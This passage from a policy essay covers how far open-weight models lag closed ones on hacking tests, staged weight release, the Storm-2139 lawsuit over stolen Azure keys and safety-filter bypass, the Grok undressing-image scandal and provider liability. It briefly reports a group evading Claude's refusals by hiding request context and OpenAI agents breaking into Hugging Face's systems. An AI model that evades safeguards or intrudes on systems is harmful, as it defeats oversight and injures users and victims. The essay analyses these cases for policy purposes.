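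AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over completely. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier, so its lag on this exercise was longer than AISI's headline range. AISI puts less weight on these exercises because it has fewer of them.

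| Measurement | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | Average of the best since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI's general tests | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI's hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI's separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

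The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The newsletter Interconnects criticises Epoch and CAISI for testing models in simple set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use. AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open models either, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

These figures don't show when an open model will match Mythos Preview. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models from before April. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Developers of open models might need much longer to repeat a jump like April's, or distillation might help them do it sooner.

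### What defenders can do in four months

If open models will soon catch up, restricting a closed model mainly gives society time to adapt. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) explains how to use that time. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. People can avoid a harmful use (for example, by making it illegal), defend against it, or remedy the damage afterwards. To do this well, a society has to keep identifying new risks, working out responses and carrying them out. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to restrictions, which become harder to maintain as more developers become able to build advanced models.

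In February 2026, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users in Firefox 148, according to Anthropic. GLM-5.2 did not reach a similar level on AISI's separate hacking tasks until June. An attacker who then used GLM-5.2 to look for the same flaws would have found them fixed in every updated browser.

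Mozilla did the same on a larger scale with Mythos Preview, fixing 271 flaws in Firefox 150. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). His optimism is reasonable for a well-staffed browser maker, although GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 serious flaws that still needed fixing.

A four-month window is worth much less to an organisation that updates slowly. Suppose 80 per cent of the remaining out-of-date copies of a browser receive a fix each month, but only 10 per cent of a hospital's machines do. The shares still exposed after four months are

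$$0.2^4\approx0.2\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.9^4\approx66\%.$$

These rates are invented, but hospitals and factories have reasons to be slow to update. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that staff often have to test an update first and may have to switch a system off to install it. Most attacks already use known flaws that somebody hasn't patched.

Fixes also create a risk, because attackers can work backwards from them, as exploit_agent did. Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes into working attacks, according to Anthropic. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet sent to users. Against such attacks, defenders have days or hours rather than four months. Software makers can help by minimizing the time between publishing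 a fix and delivering it. Mozilla normally keeps detailed flaw reports private for several months to protect people who update late, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

Some defences take far longer than four months to put in place. The new American policy on DNA screening, for example, needs almost a year to take full effect. AISI warns against applying its measurements to anything but hacking, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

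### The benefits of open models and the test of marginal risk

People who run a model themselves can keep their data private, adapt the model to their work, and be sure that nobody will change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights. Free models put downward pressure on what companies charge for access and let small firms build products without a larger competitor's permission.

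This independence matters more when a few gatekeepers control access to closed models. When the US government forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026, customers had to wait for Anthropic and the Commerce Department to reach an agreement. Nobody could have cut off people running a model on their own machines. An open model could also help a dissident or a small newspaper that a government had secretly kept off a list of approved users.

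Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions.

Supporters of open release ask critics to show marginal risk, meaning the harm a model adds to what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to assess this. An analyst identifies a threat, works out how serious it would be without open models and what defences already exist, and looks for evidence that open models make it worse. The analyst also asks how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states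 any assumptions. The paper applies this method to several kinds of misuse and finds that existing research usually provides too little evidence to establish the marginal risk.

The test rules out some weak arguments. A model that can write a convincing scam email adds little risk, because criminals can already get such emails from many sources. A new open model may add more risk in hacking. A criminal with a stolen API key can already use a stronger closed model, but the provider can spot him, cut him off and keep a record for the police. An open model lets him avoid this oversight even if it gives him no new capability, and an assessment of capability alone would miss that.

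Comparing each model only with the one before can also hide a cumulative rise in risk. If every release raises the risk by 10 per cent, each increase looks minor, but after eight releases the risk has more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1). Developers could avoid this by comparing new models with what was available on a fixed date as well as with what is available now.

### Resilience or non-proliferation

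In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that governments should rely on resilience rather than non-proliferation policies, which limit who can get powerful AI through measures such as licences, export controls and bans on open weights. They think such limits are hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and costs keep falling. They also think the limits would concentrate power in a few companies and create single points of failure. If most of a country depends on two or three models, a single flaw can affect much of the country.

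Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that misuse is best prevented in the model itself, because the model often lacks the context to recognise it. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, but an email provider can see that one account has sent thousands of strangers a suspicious link. They would therefore strengthen defences such as email filters and software security, which work no matter where the attacker got the model.

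The evidence so far supports part of this. Distillation and the short lag between closed and open-weight models show how hard it is to keep an ability within a few companies, and GTG-1002 got past Claude's refusals by hiding the context of its requests. Security fixes in Firefox protect users whichever model an attacker has, including models not yet known.

The best reply is that building resilience takes time, and restrictions are one of the few ways to gain that time. Mozilla could fix 271 flaws before a comparable model was freely available because Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to everyone. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web, adds that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. The argument is even stronger for biological weapons, because a single successful attack could kill enormous numbers of people before anyone could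 learn from it.

A restriction is therefore easiest to justify when the possible harm is severe, defenders are using the delay to fix weaknesses, and few other sources offer the same ability. It is hard to justify for ordinary writing and coding, where an open equivalent is months away at most and people lose benefits while they wait. A government that restricts models without funding repairs accepts most of the drawbacks of non-proliferation but gains little resilience.

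### Releasing weights in stages

A developer can first offer a model as a monitored service, which gives security teams time to use it to find and fix flaws. It can then publish the weights once independent tests suggest that the remaining risk is acceptable. The case for waiting is that a developer can't take back weights it has published.

Z.ai did something like this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, delaying the release of the weights while it completed safety work (Abdullahi, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). It also opened a website for disclosing flaws, where it claims its models have found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The delay was probably short, because Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model by mid-October.

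*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* observes that both sides of the open-weight debate could cite the episode. An open developer had acknowledged that its model could be dangerous, and had also shown that it could respond with a delay instead of permanent restrictions. But the delay was only as useful as the repairs made during it, and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows that GLM-5.3 could still produce working attacks in October.

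Staged release would be easier to judge if developers published their conditions for it. A developer could commit in advance to particular tests, a minimum period for defenders and an outside body that decides whether the tests were passed. At present, it can set its own conditions and drop them when a competitor publishes first. The White House's voluntary review reportedly doesn't cover open models, so in the United States the developer still decides whether to publish.

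## Legal responsibility of users and providers: Storm-2139 and Grok

When access controls fail, a court or regulator can still question the people responsible and punish them. Two cases about sexual images show how well this works. In the first, Microsoft sued people who it said had stolen access to its AI image service and sold it to others. In the second, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, altered photographs of real people to make them appear undressed for anyone who asked.

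### Suing a network of strangers

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls their network Storm-2139 and divides it into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and sold them, and users who made images with them. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that from at least July to September 2024 the defendants used stolen customer keys to get into the Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models. They made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

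American courts let a plaintiff sue "John Does" and use the court's powers to find out their names. The judge issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. After the court made the filings public in January 2025, people in chat channels that Microsoft was monitoring began guessing at the defendants' real names. Several suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others, and some people in the channels published the lawyers' personal details.

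By 27 February Microsoft had names for four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had identified two more suspects in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations, and it traced others to Austria, Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. These are all allegations, and no court appears to have tested Microsoft's evidence at a trial. Any message from someone who wants to shift the blame is poor evidence by itself.

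### What Microsoft claimed

Microsoft made seven claims. One was under the federal hacking law, two were under copyright law, one was under trade mark law and one was under racketeering law. The other two, under Virginia law, were for trespass on its computers and interference with its customers' contracts.

For the hacking claim, Microsoft must show that the defendants entered its computers without authorisation and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. In its more unusual copyright claims, Microsoft argues that the software behind its safety filters is a copyrighted work, and that bypassing its controls is therefore like breaking the copy protection on a film. The trade mark claim relies on hidden data that identified Microsoft as the source of the images.

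None of Microsoft's claims is for harm to the people in the pictures, who would have to sue separately. Microsoft sued three users who did not appear to have made any forbidden images, because using a stolen key was enough grounds to sue. Someone who made forbidden images through their own paid account would escape most of these claims.

Copyright law allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and Microsoft alleged at least 2,500 acts. That comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million. Microsoft also asked for triple damages under the racketeering law.

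To sue foreigners in Virginia, Microsoft had to connect them with the state. It pointed out that they used web addresses ending in .org and .net, which companies in Reston, Virginia, administer, and that they copied images to an Amazon computer in Virginia. As a fallback, it cited their use of American companies' services more generally. Courts may hesitate to accept the point about web addresses, since it would let Virginia courts hear cases against the owners of millions of websites worldwide.

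A court can act against a website more easily than against its owner. A company in Virginia that administers web addresses will obey an American judge even if the website's owner is in Iran and never replies. Collecting money from the owner is much harder. English courts, for example, generally won't enforce an American judgment against someone who was outside the United States and took no part in the case.

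### Whether anyone paid

Nobody in Storm-2139 appears to have paid Microsoft or gone to prison. Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing to refer suspects to the police in the United States and abroad. As of July 2026, Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its major cases, mentioned no arrest, judgment or payment in the Storm-2139 case. As of December 2025, Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), a page that tracks the lawsuit, listed no later ruling, though it does not include every court filing.

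Microsoft would probably have mentioned a conviction, because its list does so for other cases. In February 2026 an Egyptian court gave members of a group that sold phishing kits prison sentences of two to three years, and in December 2025 investigators' work on another phishing service led to arrests in Nigeria. In both cases Microsoft first seized the group's web addresses through an American court, and authorities where the suspects lived then acted. Such help from local authorities may be harder to get in Iran than in Britain.

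The lawsuit still closed a website, cut off income and exposed people who had expected to stay anonymous. Microsoft claims it had a "powerful deterrent impact", but its evidence is that Storm-2139 members panicked and accused each other, which does not show that they stopped. Some other sellers were not deterred, since Google found underground shops selling stolen access to AI models in late 2026.

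### Grok's image editor

Just before Christmas 2025, xAI added an "edit image" button to Grok that worked on any picture on the social network X, which has the same owner, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă" oameni, după scandalul „deepfake"-urilor generate de Grok*, a Romanian version of an Agence France-Presse story. Some users had it remove the clothes of women and children in pictures.

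The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It examined a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the results to the 4.6 million that Grok had produced. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Its figure is lower partly because it covers a shorter period and leaves out men and children.

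The estimate for children implies that the sample contained about 100 such images:

$$\frac{100}{20{,}000}\times4{,}600{,}000=23{,}000.$$

With so few images, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000. The researchers also had to judge ages from appearance, and they did not examine users' requests, so the totals may include invented people and adults who had consented. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) says that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the evidence, because 23,000 is an estimate, not a minimum, and countries differ on which sexualised images of children are illegal. But even half that number would be terrible for a product that anyone could use.

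xAI changed the service in steps. On 9 January 2026 it limited Grok's image features on X to paying subscribers, which gave the company payment details for each user but left the ability to undress people on sale. On 14 January X said that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualised images when users said outright that the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. By October the company had also stopped users in Britain from making or viewing pornography with the standalone Grok service.

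### Why easy access was the failure

Users of Storm-2139 had to find a criminal supplier, and most people tempted to humiliate a former girlfriend or a classmate would never look for one. Microsoft could also shut users out by replacing the stolen keys. Suppose that, of a million people, one in ten would press a button to undress somebody in an image, but only one in 10,000 would buy stolen access to do it. The button would then produce 100,000 abusers instead of 100. These invented rates illustrate how a provider can make a rare offence common by making it easy.

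The users were not especially well hidden either, since many made their requests publicly on X, where Grok replied with the picture. Victims and the company could see what had happened, so the destabilisation did not go unnoticed, although some people may never have learned that somebody had altered a photo of them.

Better identity checks would have helped the police find offenders, but Grok would still have made the images. To prevent that, xAI needed to make Grok refuse, and the company's changes in January suggest that it could have done much more before launch. It also had a warning in August 2025, when a reporter for The Verge found that Grok's video tool made topless clips of the singer Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity.

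X initially emphasised users' responsibility, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The comparison is fair to the extent that the user chose the victim and the request. But someone who uploads an image already has it, whereas xAI's system made the deepfakes.

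### What regulators have done

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January and restored access within about three weeks, after the company promised better safeguards. California's attorney general opened an investigation and demanded that xAI stop producing the images. In February French prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris as part of a wider criminal inquiry. A criminal inquiry could lead to charges against executives personally, but blocking a service can change a company's incentives within days. Blocking also cuts off everyone who was using the service lawfully.

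Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X in January. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In mid-October Ofcom (2026) reported that it had gathered extensive evidence and would now decide whether X had broken the law. If it thinks X has, it must send the company a provisional decision and consider its reply before making a final one.

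The investigation had some effect even without a verdict. Ofcom found that users who had not proved their age could still see some pornography on X, and X fixed this. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* reports that Ofcom then narrowed the rest of its investigation to illegal content and how X handles reports and complaints. But a company that corrects a problem only after an investigation starts may decide it can launch its next product just as carelessly.

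The European Commission opened its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle writes that X did not assess Grok in any of its three risk reports and that the Commission had not decided the case by 3 December. X's omission should be easier to prove than its responsibility for each image, because the Commission can read the reports.

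A dispute can continue long after a regulator's decision. The European Commission had earlier fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, and in September 2026 the US government announced that it would support Musk's challenge to the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. X had meanwhile agreed to make changes, and MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved its plan in July. The plan presumably concerns the earlier violations, since the Commission had made no finding about Grok.

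### Who can be made to answer

| Party | What somebody must prove | Who can reach it across borders | Whether the penalty changes incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | That this person asked for the image, and usually that an adult subject did not consent | Police where the user lives | Yes, if users expect to be caught |
| Reseller | That the person knowingly sold unlawful access or tools | Courts can seize websites, but arrests need local help | Only briefly if a new website is cheap |
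| Provider | That it broke a particular duty or carelessly ignored a foreseeable danger | Any country where it has assets or needs customers | Yes, if the penalty exceeds what it saves |
| Platform | That it failed to assess risks or deal with illegal posts | Any country where it has assets or needs customers | Yes, though it may also remove legal posts |

Users are the most blameworthy, and criminal law increasingly covers them. Since February 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or ask someone else to create one. American federal law makes it a crime to publish such images, including AI-made ones, but not to make them and keep them private. Prosecuting even 1 per cent of the people behind millions of images would overwhelm most police forces, so these laws can punish the worst offenders but cannot replace prevention.

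Resellers are a better target than individual users because closing one business can stop many users. They are also easier to blame than providers, since a person who sells stolen keys can hardly claim to be running a general-purpose service. But Storm-2139's sellers were spread over several countries, and their main assets were software and keys, which they could copy or replace.

Large providers and platforms can't disappear so easily. xAI is based in the United States but wants customers in Britain and Europe, so regulators there can threaten its access to those markets. They have less power over a small developer with no European office, which could ignore a fine. A large company may also have a powerful ally, as the US government's support for Musk shows.

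The same corporate group ran both Grok and X, so it could not plausibly blame an outside company. The law still treats the two services differently. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate how the standalone Grok service created illegal images, because the Online Safety Act does not cover every kind of chatbot. Its case is therefore about X. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images. Platforms can stop copies from spreading, but victims would be better off if the images were never created.

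### The rules for providers

| Rule | Maximum fine | Does it cover misuse by others? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models; fines possible since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Indirectly, because providers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce serious risks |
| EU ban on AI systems for intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes, it covers supply and use |
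| California's SB 53, from 2026 | $1 million per violation | No, it tests whether developers meet their own duties and commitments |
| Illinois' audits of large developers, from 2028 | – | No, an audit examines the developer's own practices |

Under the AI Act, a criminal's misuse of a general-purpose model does not by itself put the provider in breach. The Commission has to show that the provider intentionally or negligently failed in one of its own duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models demands much more, including extensive measures to prevent misuse. The paper also warns that responsibility for an agent is split among the model's provider, the company that builds a product with it and the business that uses the product.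 Requiring the model's provider to disclose information to the other two does not settle who should have prevented the harm.

The new ban deals with misuse more directly. It targets tools that generate or alter sexually explicit images to show an identifiable person who has not consented, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that removing content after the harm is done "is not nearly enough". The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools away from their users, though the requests do not imply that the companies have broken any rule. An app removed from the main app stores loses most of its customers, wherever its developer lives.

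The ban is easy to apply to an app that advertises undressing people. It is harder to apply to a general image editor, because most of its uses are legal and regulators will have to decide whether the provider has done enough to prevent the illegal ones. The AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A teenager who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo may therefore be liable under national criminal law, while the company that supplied the tool is liable under the Act.

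Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new rules or should enforce the ones it has. The ban is useful because it makes supplying the tool an offence, so enforcement can begin before an image spreads. It won't help much if a company can launch another product before each case ends.

American state laws focus on whether developers keep their own promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would face a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, or 0.01 per cent of its revenue, compared with $300 million if the maximum were 3 per cent.

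The promises may also be too vague to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria and gave them between 8 and 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Many companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, so an outsider cannot tell whether they have broken a commitment. The scores are low partly because SaferAI, the organisation behind the assessment, used a demanding standard that it adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. But a company that adopted every best practice already in use would score 54 per cent.

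Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies wrote without checking whether they followed it. Audits like those planned in Illinois could do some of that checking. Neither kind of review would necessarily have prevented the Grok scandal, because safety frameworks mostly concern disasters such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks. A company could follow its framework perfectly and still release an image editor that undresses people in photos. An auditor's report could still help a victim in court if it showed that managers had ignored a warning.

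### Should providers pay for what users do?

Providers can often prevent misuse more cheaply than anyone else. Users may be anonymous or have no money, while the victims of an AI-made image can protect themselves only by keeping every photograph of themselves off the internet. If providers never have to pay for the harm, they save the cost of safeguards and other people bear the consequences.

American judges have long used a simple formula to decide whether someone was careless. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

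$$B<pL,$$

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *p* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that one image edit in 1,000 undresses a real person and does $500 of harm, and that a filter costing 1 cent per edit would stop 90 per cent of these. The filter prevents an average of 45 cents of harm per edit (0.001 × 0.9 × $500), so it would be negligent to leave it out. If only one edit in 100,000 were abusive, the filter would prevent less than half a cent of harm and might not be worth its cost.

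These figures are invented, and nobody can quantify this kind of humiliation exactly. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates that about two in three of Grok's images were sexualised. If that is even roughly right, it would be very hard to argue that a filter was not worthwhile.

A stricter rule would make providers pay for all misuse, however careful they had been. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, which requires internal documents that only the company has. But Microsoft would owe damages to the celebrities in the Storm-2139 images, even though the perpetrators used keys stolen from its customers and it had safeguards in place. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's deliberate crime, unless the crime was foreseeable and the first person had a duty to prevent it.

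Strict liability would also make providers refuse legitimate requests more often. They would pay when a request leads to harm, but receive only a small part of the benefit when a biologist finds a treatment or a tester repairs a hospital's software. Cautious filters already block useful answers to biologists' questions. Large companies could insure themselves and raise their prices, but a small developer might have to close. Developers of open-weight models would face claims over copies they cannot monitor or withdraw.

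A duty to take reasonable care avoids most of these problems. It would hold xAI responsible for foreseeable misuse that a simple restriction could have reduced, and would normally excuse a provider that took sensible precautions but was still deceived by a skilled criminal. But courts need years to work out what is reasonable, and safeguards change every few months. Regulators could help by setting minimum precautions for particular products, such as testing before release whether an image editor can be used for sexual abuse, and updating them as better ones become available.

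As in the Malaysian case, any form of liability could discourage providers from disclosing misuse. Legislators could require providers to report serious misuse and could reduce the penalty for those that report it promptly, while leaving victims free to claim compensation.
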